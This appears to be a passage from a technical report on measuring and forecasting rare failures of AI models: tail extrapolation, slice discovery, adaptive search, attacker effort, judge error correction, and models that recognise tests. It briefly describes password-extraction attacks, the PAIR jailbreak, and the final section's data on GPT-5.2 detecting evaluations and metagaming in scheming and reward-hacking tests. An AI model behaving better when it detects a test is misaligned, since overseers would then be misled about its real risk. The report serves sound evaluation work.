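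An evaluator couldn't correct for the missing answers simply by scaling up the forecast afterwards. Suppose the fixed sentence accounts for one in 1,000 of the harmful answers to every query. In the worked example, the true p would then be one in 1,000 for the one-in-100 query and one in 100 for the one-in-1,000 query. A line through those points gives 13% for the one-in-100,000 query, whereas multiplying the original forecast by 1,000 gives 34%.

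For behaviour frequency, the measure was the probability of a single revealing word, given the words before it in the fixed sentence. This takes just as little computation and gives higher values, but it represents the case where an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harm. The team sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the revealing word. When too few queries produced a failure, they sampled 500 answers per query instead. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for the assumption that the deployment would be no worse than the test. When p passed 50% only in the deployment set, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time.

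These results are good, but they cover fairly common failures. With 500 answers per query, an evaluator will usually miss a failure whose p is far below one in 500, so the experiment can't show whether the method works when every p in the test is one in a million. Importance sampling could estimate values that small, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Angell and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast. They took their estimates of p for the 7,725 reworded harmful requests, put a random 30% of these queries in a test set and used it to predict results for the rest. If a share F of the test queries has a p no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is:

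1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of the test queries exceed a threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions matched the results for the unseen queries well.

This check was easier than forecasting a real deployment. The 25 rewordings of each request were divided at random, so nearly every request appeared in both sets, and the "unseen" queries closely resembled the test queries. A stricter check would keep all the rewordings of some requests out of the test set. The formula also doesn't extrapolate. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size.

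### A kind of input missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, make the most serious objection to extending the line. They divide the error in the forecast of the highest score into three parts:

forecast − true value ≈ noise + curvature − gap

The noise exists even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the ten highest scores in a test vary by chance. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor. Forecasts also tend to be too high, because the usual way of assigning rarities treats the top scores as slightly more common than they are on average. On a straight tail, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is typically as high as it should be for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.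 Evaluators can remove this bias by assigning the rarities differently, but not the noise.

How much the scores curve depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line beyond the test, and too low if they rise faster.

The gap appears when the deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. If this kind makes up a share ε of inputs, the chance that a test of m queries misses it and a deployment of N queries includes it is:

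(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If one input in 10,000 is of a certain kind, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 inputs contains none of that kind while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the common inputs. In the worked example, that line gives a failure probability of 0.034% for the worst query. If the model fails half the time on the missing kind, the true figure is 50%, nearly 1,500 times higher.

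A better curve wouldn't help if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, because no method that uses only common inputs could then forecast the rare failures. The patchy model from the start of this report is the extreme case because it never fails outside its bad slice. A test that misses the slice gives a p of zero for every query, which leaves no trend to extend.

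Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real WildChat messages labeled "toxic". They defined p as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one example, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest p among 2,050 others for the smallest Qwen3 model. The true value was 3.2%, and the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment was only eight times the size of the test. They picked this example because its error was large. Across many random splits of the same messages, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 30.

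An offensive first word is often harmless, for instance when a user asks for a swear word, so these results don't measure danger. But they suggest that Jones and colleagues' queries were unusually easy to forecast from. All the queries about a given substance came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably much more alike than messages from thousands of people.

An evaluator could make a separate forecast for each known kind of input, which would leave out only the unknown kinds. An evaluator could also measure the tail instead of extrapolating it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports doing this for answers that use extreme amounts of computing, in ten open-weight models and two leading closed ones. But the measurement covers only the evaluator's specified distribution of prompts, which may also lack the unknown kinds of input. Jones and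 colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest p after release. The forecast would then include new kinds of input as users send them, but it would not protect the first users who do.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it. Because the split changes at each step, the model can't reduce the error just by memorising which inputs are in the test set.

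The danger is that a model could become more predictable by failing more often. This happened in a trial run, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise an input's risk score.

Researchers tried this in two toy settings. In the first, a small Qwen3 model is given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most of the user's messages are moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% are attacks that a computer has optimised against the model. A test of 44 messages usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. After training on 33 passwords, the squared error of the forecasts on seven new passwords was about 60 times smaller. Ordinary safety training, correcting the forecasts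 with a formula, and the two combined each reduced the error less than sixfold.

In the second setting, a simple agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of grids are full of traps. Training with the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to earn more reward did just as well, with a factor of 15. The new method had an advantage only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts with a formula, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

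These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error only about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller.

Training also made the password model far safer, lowering the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. This complicates the result because lowering the riskiest scores can bring the scores in the tail closer together, which makes the tail easier to forecast whatever its shape. When the researchers adjusted for this effect in a harder version of the game, the forecasts were worse than before training. They regard the gain from the narrower spread as real, and it is, but a developer has little need for a forecast when the probability of a leak is 10⁻⁴⁰.

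A gentler version of the training is more relevant to developers who want an accurate forecast without changing the model much. It keeps the scores near their original values and limits how far the tail can shrink. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat messages, so the typical error roughly halved. Most of this gain remained after the adjustment for squeezing. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat messages.

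Training against a measurement can also make the measurement less trustworthy. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

### Kinds of input that training lacked

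All these tests used new passwords, grids and messages of the same kinds as those in training, a limit Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge. In one experiment, though, the test set contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment set contained the others. The squared error before training was more than four times as high as usual, and training reduced it by a factor of 59. But the model had been trained on samples of every type of attack in the deployment set.

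The method is not guaranteed to work as well on types of input that were absent from training. Training closes the gap partly by lowering the scores of rare, risky inputs towards the line, so it needs examples of those inputs. The effect might spread to unfamiliar attacks, as the effects of ordinary safety training sometimes do, but training might also make the forecast worse. Suppose training lowers the forecast in the worked example from 3.4 in 10,000 to one in a billion, but the model still fails half the time on an unfamiliar kind of input. The forecast would go from 1,500 times too low to 500 million times too low, and the developer would have more confidence in it.

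Researchers could test this by leaving one type of attack, such as the optimised messages, out of training. They would then forecast from ordinary messages and see whether the highest scores on the omitted type fell near the line. Schwarzer and Niekum don't report such an experiment. Even a good result would cover only the type of attack the researchers had thought to leave out.

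## What if nobody knows in advance which inputs fail?

Oversampling works only where someone has already guessed that the risk is high. A classifier trained on last year's failures may not flag a new kind, and a proposal distribution may never produce it. So evaluators also search for high-failure slices that nobody has identified, either by looking for patterns in the failures they have or by trying new inputs until some fail. These searches find real problems, but estimating failure rates takes further work, because a slice chosen for its failures usually looks worse than it is.

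### Subgroups nobody had labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

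The researchers measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The model achieved 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and only 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The model performed worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. The researchers call unrecognised subgroups like this one *hidden stratification*.

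Labelling 643 hip fractures by type revealed a similar pattern in another model. It detected 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses.

Labelling types in advance covers only the subgroups the labeller thinks of. Looking through mistakes depends on someone spotting the pattern, which is hard if a subgroup has few cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the X-rays into clusters of similar images, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, versus 84% in the low-error cluster, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On a second set of X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

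### Grouping failures automatically

Most automatic methods for *slice discovery* use a model to turn each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs, and then look for groups of inputs with similar embeddings and many errors. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the bad slice. The data were photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The best method, their own, found the slice in only 36% of cases, and earlier methods found it in less than a quarter.

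The choice of embedding affects which slices an algorithm can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. If that variation causes the failures, the network's own embedding may not group the failing images together. The number of groups also matters, and according to *CB-SLICE* (2026), researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

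*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses in language models by having one model describe the skill that each test question requires, then repeatedly clustering the descriptions into a tree of broad and narrow skills. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements correctly, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. The method runs a statistical test at many points in the tree without correcting for the number of tests, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the weaknesses it finds may be due to chance.

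A person can also help to define the slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that repeatedly selects the online comment it can classify with least confidence, and a person then labels whether that comment belongs to the slice. A few hundred labels were enough for slices with obvious shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were harder. One type of classifier hardly improved on them over the first 1,000 labels, though a carefully tuned neural network identified the "disagree" slice with 86% accuracy after 250. Accuracy would be a poor measure for a very rare slice, because if the slice is 0.1% of the data, a classifier that excludes every comment is 99.9% accurate.

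### Choosing each test from the results so far

As *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes, methods that sort existing results can find only slices already in the test data. In an adaptive search, the evaluator instead uses each result to choose the next input.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, did this for a simulated car following another car. A simplified calculation, which assumed hard braking, had produced a set of supposedly safe speeds and distances. The researchers then simulated gentler braking and looked for collisions within that set. To choose the tests, they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried case from the results of similar cases and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Most of the time, they tested the case with the lowest value of:

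|m − 0.5| − κσ

Here m is the predicted result (0 for safe and 1 for a collision), σ is its uncertainty, and κ controls how strongly the search favours uncertain cases. The formula selects cases near the boundary between safety and failure, or where the prediction is very uncertain. The rest of the time, the search picked a case at random to avoid getting stuck in one place. The collisions were in a small region at the edge of the "safe" set.

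*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the Norwegian certification company where one of the researchers works, summarises the method as find, target, certify. After the search, the evaluator uses defensive sampling to draw some new cases from the risky region and the rest from ordinary operation.

The ordinary cases helped in a second experiment, with a drone, because the region the search had marked out missed some of the failures. Only 15% of the cases came from that region, so the final estimate still covered the failures outside it. However, the improvement over plain random sampling was small. After a million simulations, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%, which is far from rare.

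A text prompt doesn't come with numerical coordinates the way a car's position does. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, instead uses embeddings or the results of earlier models on the same questions. The paper reports failure detection rates two to five times those of other ways of generating test questions.

ProEval also estimates a model's average performance by filling in predicted results for untested questions. The estimate can be far off if the new model fails in different ways from earlier models, because no reweighting corrects the predictions. On a safety benchmark with 1% of the items tested, two of the three main versions were off by 18 and 25 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 10. The third version, which used earlier models' results, was off by 7.

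*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures by alternating between questions on new topics and variations on questions that look promising. To group the failures, it embeds a description of each mistake along with the question, so that clusters reflect how the model fails as well as the topic. The failures it found in Llama-3.1-8B formed 19 clusters, compared with four for failures on existing benchmarks.

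Llama-3.1-8B got 86% of the questions in one of these searches wrong. That figure doesn't show how often the model would fail in use, because the search favours areas where the model has already failed. The clusters can't give a failure rate either, because they contain only failures. To measure a rate, the evaluator has to turn each cluster into a rule that depends only on the input, such as "questions that require converting units", and test the model on new inputs that fit the rule.

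A search can find more failures without finding new kinds of failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that would make a Qwen model fail on 241 questions it had answered correctly. The search made individual failures easier to find but revealed no new type of rewording that worked across questions.

### Which prompts deserve more answers?

Evaluators can also search for failures by repeating prompts that have seemed safe so far. Broadwater and Broadwater did this with the classifier described earlier, which ranks prompts that have not failed in five answers. It used an embedding of the prompt and 35 text features, such as readability and negation. They trained it without any prompts that shared an intent with the ones it scored, which made it harder for the classifier to succeed by recognising near-copies.

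For Qwen, sampling 150 answers to each prompt in the riskiest tenth found 2.54 times as many failing prompts as doing so for the same number of randomly chosen prompts would (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, it found 1.87 times as many (1.34 to 2.36). To find as many failing prompts for Qwen by random choice, a tester would have to sample answers to about 1,250 prompts instead of 493, or about 114,000 more answers.

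A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, with gains of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Both methods learn from failures in the first run, so they have little information about kinds of failure that didn't occur in it. Most of the prompts on which Qwen later failed also ranked outside the top tenth, so, as Broadwater and Broadwater say, a low score doesn't establish that a prompt is safe.

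### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a model fails on exactly 1% of prompts in each of 20 slices. An evaluator who doesn't know this tries 100 prompts from each. On average, chance alone will produce results like these:

| Failures in 100 prompts | Number of slices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 or more | 0.4 |

About seven slices will show no failures. The worst slice will show a failure rate of 3.2% on average, more than three times the true rate, and has an 81% chance of showing at least 3%. The exaggeration is greater for rarer failures. In the earlier example with 20 slices and a true rate of 5%, the worst slice's measured rate was slightly less than twice the true rate.

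The simplest remedy is to test the chosen slice again on new prompts, where its failure rate will be 1% on average. The evaluator has to exclude the first 100 prompts from the estimate, because combining them with 100 new ones would still give about 2.1%.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about long documents and compared its error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties. One property, a high density of names and similar phrases, seemed to lower the error rate by 36 percentage points. On questions they had set aside, the difference was only 5 points. The property may still have some effect, but 36 points was a poor estimate of its size.

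Evaluators can also raise the standard of evidence to account for the number of slices they examine. In the example with 20 slices, a particular slice would have four or more failures by chance only 1.8% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But there is a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 slices will have that many. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of slices, which lowers the threshold for each slice to 0.25%. A slice then needs six failures to meet it, and the chance that any of the 20 reaches six by chance alone is about 1%.

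The stricter test also misses more bad slices. A slice with a 4% failure rate would have a 57% chance of reaching four failures but only a 21% chance of reaching six. The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged slices, which makes sense if the evaluator is going to retest them anyway. Repantis and colleagues' property had a p-value of 0.008 on its own but 0.28 after this correction.

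They also propose their own method, JANUS, which shuffles the labels of each property among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that pass must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on fresh questions. In simulated audits with no real patterns, JANUS gave more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg, so evaluators have little reason to prefer it. The two-stage design is more useful, because it reduced false alarms with both methods. On the long-document questions, requiring confirmation on fresh data cut the share of audits with a false alarm from 23% to 8.5% for JANUS, and from 4.6% to 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

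A third remedy, *shrinkage*, moves each slice's measured rate towards the overall rate:

adjusted rate = overall rate + B × (slice's rate − overall rate)

B is the variance of the true rates between slices, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to sampling. With 100 prompts per slice and an overall rate of 1%, sampling alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, B is 0.2, and a slice with a measured rate of 4% gets an adjusted rate of 1.6%. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, B is 0.8 and the adjusted rate is 3.4%. The evaluator can estimate the variance of the true rates from how much more the measured rates vary than sampling alone would explain.

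Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can hide the concentrated failures that the evaluator wants to find. Suppose a slice has only four prompts and the model fails on two. If the true rates vary by 0.5 points, B is 0.01 and the adjusted rate is about 1.5%. Yet if the slice's true rate were 1%, two or more failures in four prompts would happen only once in about 1,700 tests. The formula assumes that slices differ modestly, and a slice with a true failure rate of 50% would break that assumption. Shrinkage can keep evaluators from overreacting to a ranking of slices, but they should retest a result like this one before dismissing it.

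### When a search finds nothing

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search because the cases aren't a random sample. An evaluator who chooses 3,000 prompts and finds no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

How much an empty search lowers the chance of a failure depends on how often the method finds failures that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a bad slice, and uses a method that finds 36% of such slices, as Domino did. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39%. Evaluators can measure the detection rate by planting failures of known size, though unknown failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

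Repantis and colleagues used simulation to do such a check after finding no confirmed patterns on two public benchmarks with 150 and 115 questions. With samples of that size, their method would have detected a difference of 15 percentage points between two halves of the data less than 10% of the time. For about an 80% chance of detection, the difference would have to be 36 or 37 points on the first benchmark and 46 or 47 on the second. Their failure to find patterns therefore doesn't rule out fairly large differences, and a slice containing 0.1% of the data would be far harder to detect than one containing half.

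Dietrich and colleagues' final sample can be used to estimate the failure rate, because the evaluator knows each case's chance of selection. But their general formula gives a needlessly loose bound if the sample contains no failures. With 10,000 cases, 15% of them from the risky region, its 95% upper bound is about 0.10%. Applying the rule of three to the 8,500 ordinary cases alone gives a tighter bound of 0.035%. Targeted cases help measure failures that exist, but if there are none, nearly all the evidence about ordinary use comes from the ordinary cases.

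Evaluators therefore still need a random sample from outside the slices they know about, just as they need one from the conversations a classifier doesn't flag. If that sample contains a failure, they can start the next search from that failure.

### When someone is looking for the failing input

Attackers look for requests that work, so a request's frequency in ordinary traffic doesn't measure the risk from attackers. Suppose one odd phrasing always gets working instructions for a nerve agent, and ordinary users send it once in a billion conversations. At ten million conversations a day, ordinary use would produce one failure every 100 days on average. But an attacker who can find the phrasing in 300 attempts may need only an afternoon, and can then use it at will.

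A better measure is the effort an attacker needs for a first success, in attempts, hours or money. ProEval includes a simple version called "samples to first failure". If attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, an attacker would need 1/p attempts on average. But real attackers learn from refusals, so evaluators should measure the effort directly instead of calculating it from a success rate per attempt.

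The error rate per question can differ greatly from an attack's final success rate. The ProbeLLM study also ran PAIR, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompts, against Llama-3.1-8B. Between 35% and 46% of PAIR's individual questions produced an error, depending on the benchmark, but its final success rate was between 90% and 99%. Those errors were mostly wrong answers to test questions, not dangerous help. Still, an evaluator who reported only the rate per question would greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

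The results also have to include attackers who give up. Suppose ten testers each get 500 attempts. Six succeed, after 20, 45, 80, 150, 260 and 420 attempts, and four never do. The successful testers needed 163 attempts on average, but that average leaves out the four who failed, and half of the ten had still not succeeded after 260 attempts. The clearest way to report this is a table or curve that shows the share of testers who have succeeded by each number of attempts. For a failure that does most of its damage the first time, the evaluator should also report the fastest success, here 20 attempts.

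If nobody succeeds, the sample size is the number of attackers rather than the number of attempts, because one person's attempts tend to follow the same ideas. If 20 independent testers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed with the same budget is 14%. The result is weak evidence about attackers with more skill, better tools or more time. It also stops holding once someone publishes a working attack, because others can copy it.

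## How do judge errors and recognisable tests distort a rare rate?

The sampling methods described so far correct for how test cases are chosen, but not for a judge that miscounts failures or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. With either problem, a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

### When half the detections are false

A judge's *recall*, r, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share rp of all answers and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p), so:

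measured rate = rp + f(1 − p)

Dobi and colleagues used this formula to study labelling errors at Pinterest. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, it will flag 900 real failures and 999 sound answers in a million. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and about half of the flagged answers are sound.

The same errors matter much less when failures are common. The classifier in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. It flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, and correcting for both errors raises this only to 26.5%, because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If only 0.1% of skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 5.9%, and only about one flagged skill in 70 would have been vulnerable.

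When failures are rare, a judge's recall affects the measured rate less than its false positive rate does. If the Pinterest judge's recall fell from 90% to 50%, the measured rate would fall from 0.19% to 0.15%. If its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the measured rate would rise to 0.59%. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

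Recall matters more when the aim is to find new kinds of failure. A false alarm takes an expert a few minutes to check, but nobody looks at a failure that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a failure rate from zero detections. An evaluator may therefore want a lenient judge to search for failures and a strict one to measure their rate.

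### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But the evaluator has to know the false positive rate, f, very precisely. If experts check 1,000 sound answers and the judge has flagged none of them, f could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is more than the measured rate of 0.19%.

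Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[Var(measured rate) + p²Var(r) + (1 − p)²Var(f)] / (r − f)²

When p is small, the p² term makes uncertainty about recall almost irrelevant, while uncertainty about f keeps nearly its full weight. Experts would have to check about 100,000 sound answers to estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is a tenth of the true failure rate in the example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r is not much larger than f, which makes the denominator small.

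The corrected rate can be negative when the measured rate is below the judge's estimated false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of items were similar. The model wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. This rule is reasonable for common events, but with only 94 pairs, the real false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If a failure's true rate is much smaller than that uncertainty, an evaluator who followed the rule would report zero about half the time.

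Some evaluators therefore do not normally use the corrected rate as their main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses code to verify some violations and a judge to look for the rest. Its main results are the verified rate, as a lower bound, and the uncorrected total. It gives the corrected rate only as a check on how much judge error could matter. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels approaches the smallest change Pinterest needs to detect.

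### Measuring the judge's errors on the right cases

A judge usually makes more mistakes on some kinds of input than on others. Suppose risky conversations are 1% of traffic, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound answers in them and 0.01% of sound answers elsewhere. Its false positive rate over all traffic is then about 0.03%, but an evaluator who checks it on a set that is half risky conversations will estimate that rate at about 1%. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of failures, the measured failure rate is about 0.12%. Subtracting 0.03% and dividing by 0.9 recovers the true rate, whereas subtracting 1% gives a negative rate.

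Pinterest avoids this by sending people a random subsample of the model-labelled items, drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and given the same weights. The resulting error rates describe the judge's performance on the views the company wants to measure. Error rates on a set of hard cases can be very different. On one such set of expert-labelled items, several language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. At that rate, nearly all detections of a one-in-1,000 violation would be false, but the reviewer would probably do better on ordinary images.

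Unequal weights magnify false positives in stratified samples, as they do in importance sampling. In the earlier test of 3,090 risky and 6,910 ordinary conversations, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about seven of the ordinary ones. Each of those seven counts as 1,433 conversations, which would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.021% to about 0.12%.

Pinterest calculates how much each violation contributes to the day's estimate. When the rate jumps, the company relabels the same sample and has experts check the violations that contribute most before accepting the change. Dobi and colleagues justify this by pointing out that judge errors tend to push rare rates upwards. The check is a sensible way to investigate an alarm, but it has its own bias because it removes false positives and never restores missed violations. An evaluator who checked only unwelcome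 results would gradually make a system look safer than it is.

### Having experts regrade a sample

In two-phase grading, experts regrade some of the answers the judge has labelled, using the two-phase sampling described earlier. Suppose the Pinterest-style judge labels 100,000 answers, 100 of which are failures. It flags 190 answers, of which 90 are real failures, and misses the other ten failures. Experts then grade all 190 flagged answers and a random 5,000 of the rest.

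The 190 gradings remove all the false positives. Finding the missed failures is harder, because the 5,000 unflagged answers will contain only half a failure on average. If the experts find none, they will estimate the failure rate at 0.09%, but by the rule of three, the judge could have missed up to 60 failures, which would raise the rate to 0.15%. If they find one failure, it counts for about 20, because they graded one unflagged answer in 20.

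*Prediction-powered inference* is a modern version of this approach. Its basic form uses a random sample of answers that both the judge and the experts have labelled:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example, this averages 0.19% + (0.10% − 0.19%), or 0.10%. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, though a bad judge makes it less precise. A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts how much to rely on the judge:

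estimated rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic form, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate. The table shows how precisely each method would estimate the failure rate in the 100,000 answers if experts graded 5,190 of them.

| Answers that experts grade | Use of the judge's labels | Standard error as a share of the true rate |
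|---|---|---|
| 5,190 at random | None | 43% |
| 5,190 at random | Basic form (λ = 1) | 45% |
| 5,190 at random | PPI++ with the best λ (0.47) | 32% |
| All 190 flagged and 5,000 others | To choose which answers to grade | 14% |

The basic form does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge makes 110 mistakes and there are only 100 failures. The judge is most useful here for deciding which answers the experts should see. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a line of research that treats this decision as importance sampling, where experts are more likely to label the items that contribute most to the variance.

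*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, addresses the same problem by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports selected by an earlier step. At a rate of one in 1,000, even a small false positive rate would have produced false positives that outnumbered the real cases. Cases were about 1,000 times as common in the selected reports, so the correction worked well there, but it can't account for cases in the other reports.

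Experts may also want to stop grading once the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if they do, because someone who keeps recomputing the interval will eventually see a convincing result by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid whenever the experts stop, even if the judge's labels determine which items they grade.

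The Rogan–Gladen correction lets developers reuse old expert gradings for each new model, provided the judge makes the same errors on the old and new models' answers. But a new model may phrase its bad advice more persuasively, which would lower the judge's recall without anyone noticing. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh expert gradings of the new model's answers, so it works even if the judge's errors change.

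### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct. OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated the same answers in its mental health test agreed 71–77% of the time. If each answer had a correct verdict and the clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 13–18% of the time. A majority vote of three would reduce that to 5–8%. But clinicians may also disagree about what a good answer is, which voting can't resolve.

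This much disagreement can't explain a jump in compliance from 27% to 92%, but it could easily affect a comparison between 92% and 94%. Even occasional expert mistakes matter when failures are rare. If the experts in the two-phase example wrongly failed five of the 5,000 unflagged answers (one in 1,000), those five mistakes would count as 100 failures and double the estimated rate. A second expert should therefore confirm any failure found in that group.

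Judge errors are also harder to notice when the same judge produces both the forecast and the result. In the deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues measured unsafe answers about self-harm at 3.7 per 100,000 in real use. The judge's false positive rate can therefore be no higher than about that figure, which is excellent but could still account for every detection. The forecast of 5.5 per 100,000 was close, but the same false alarms would have appeared in both figures. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier work, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect. They add that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

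### Tests that look like tests

Judge errors usually make a rare failure look more common than it is. If the model recognises the test, the failure may look less common than it is. These two errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible result doesn't show that either is small.

Williams and colleagues measured whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the conversations for statements that someone was testing its safety, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how others will oversee or grade its work.

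| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

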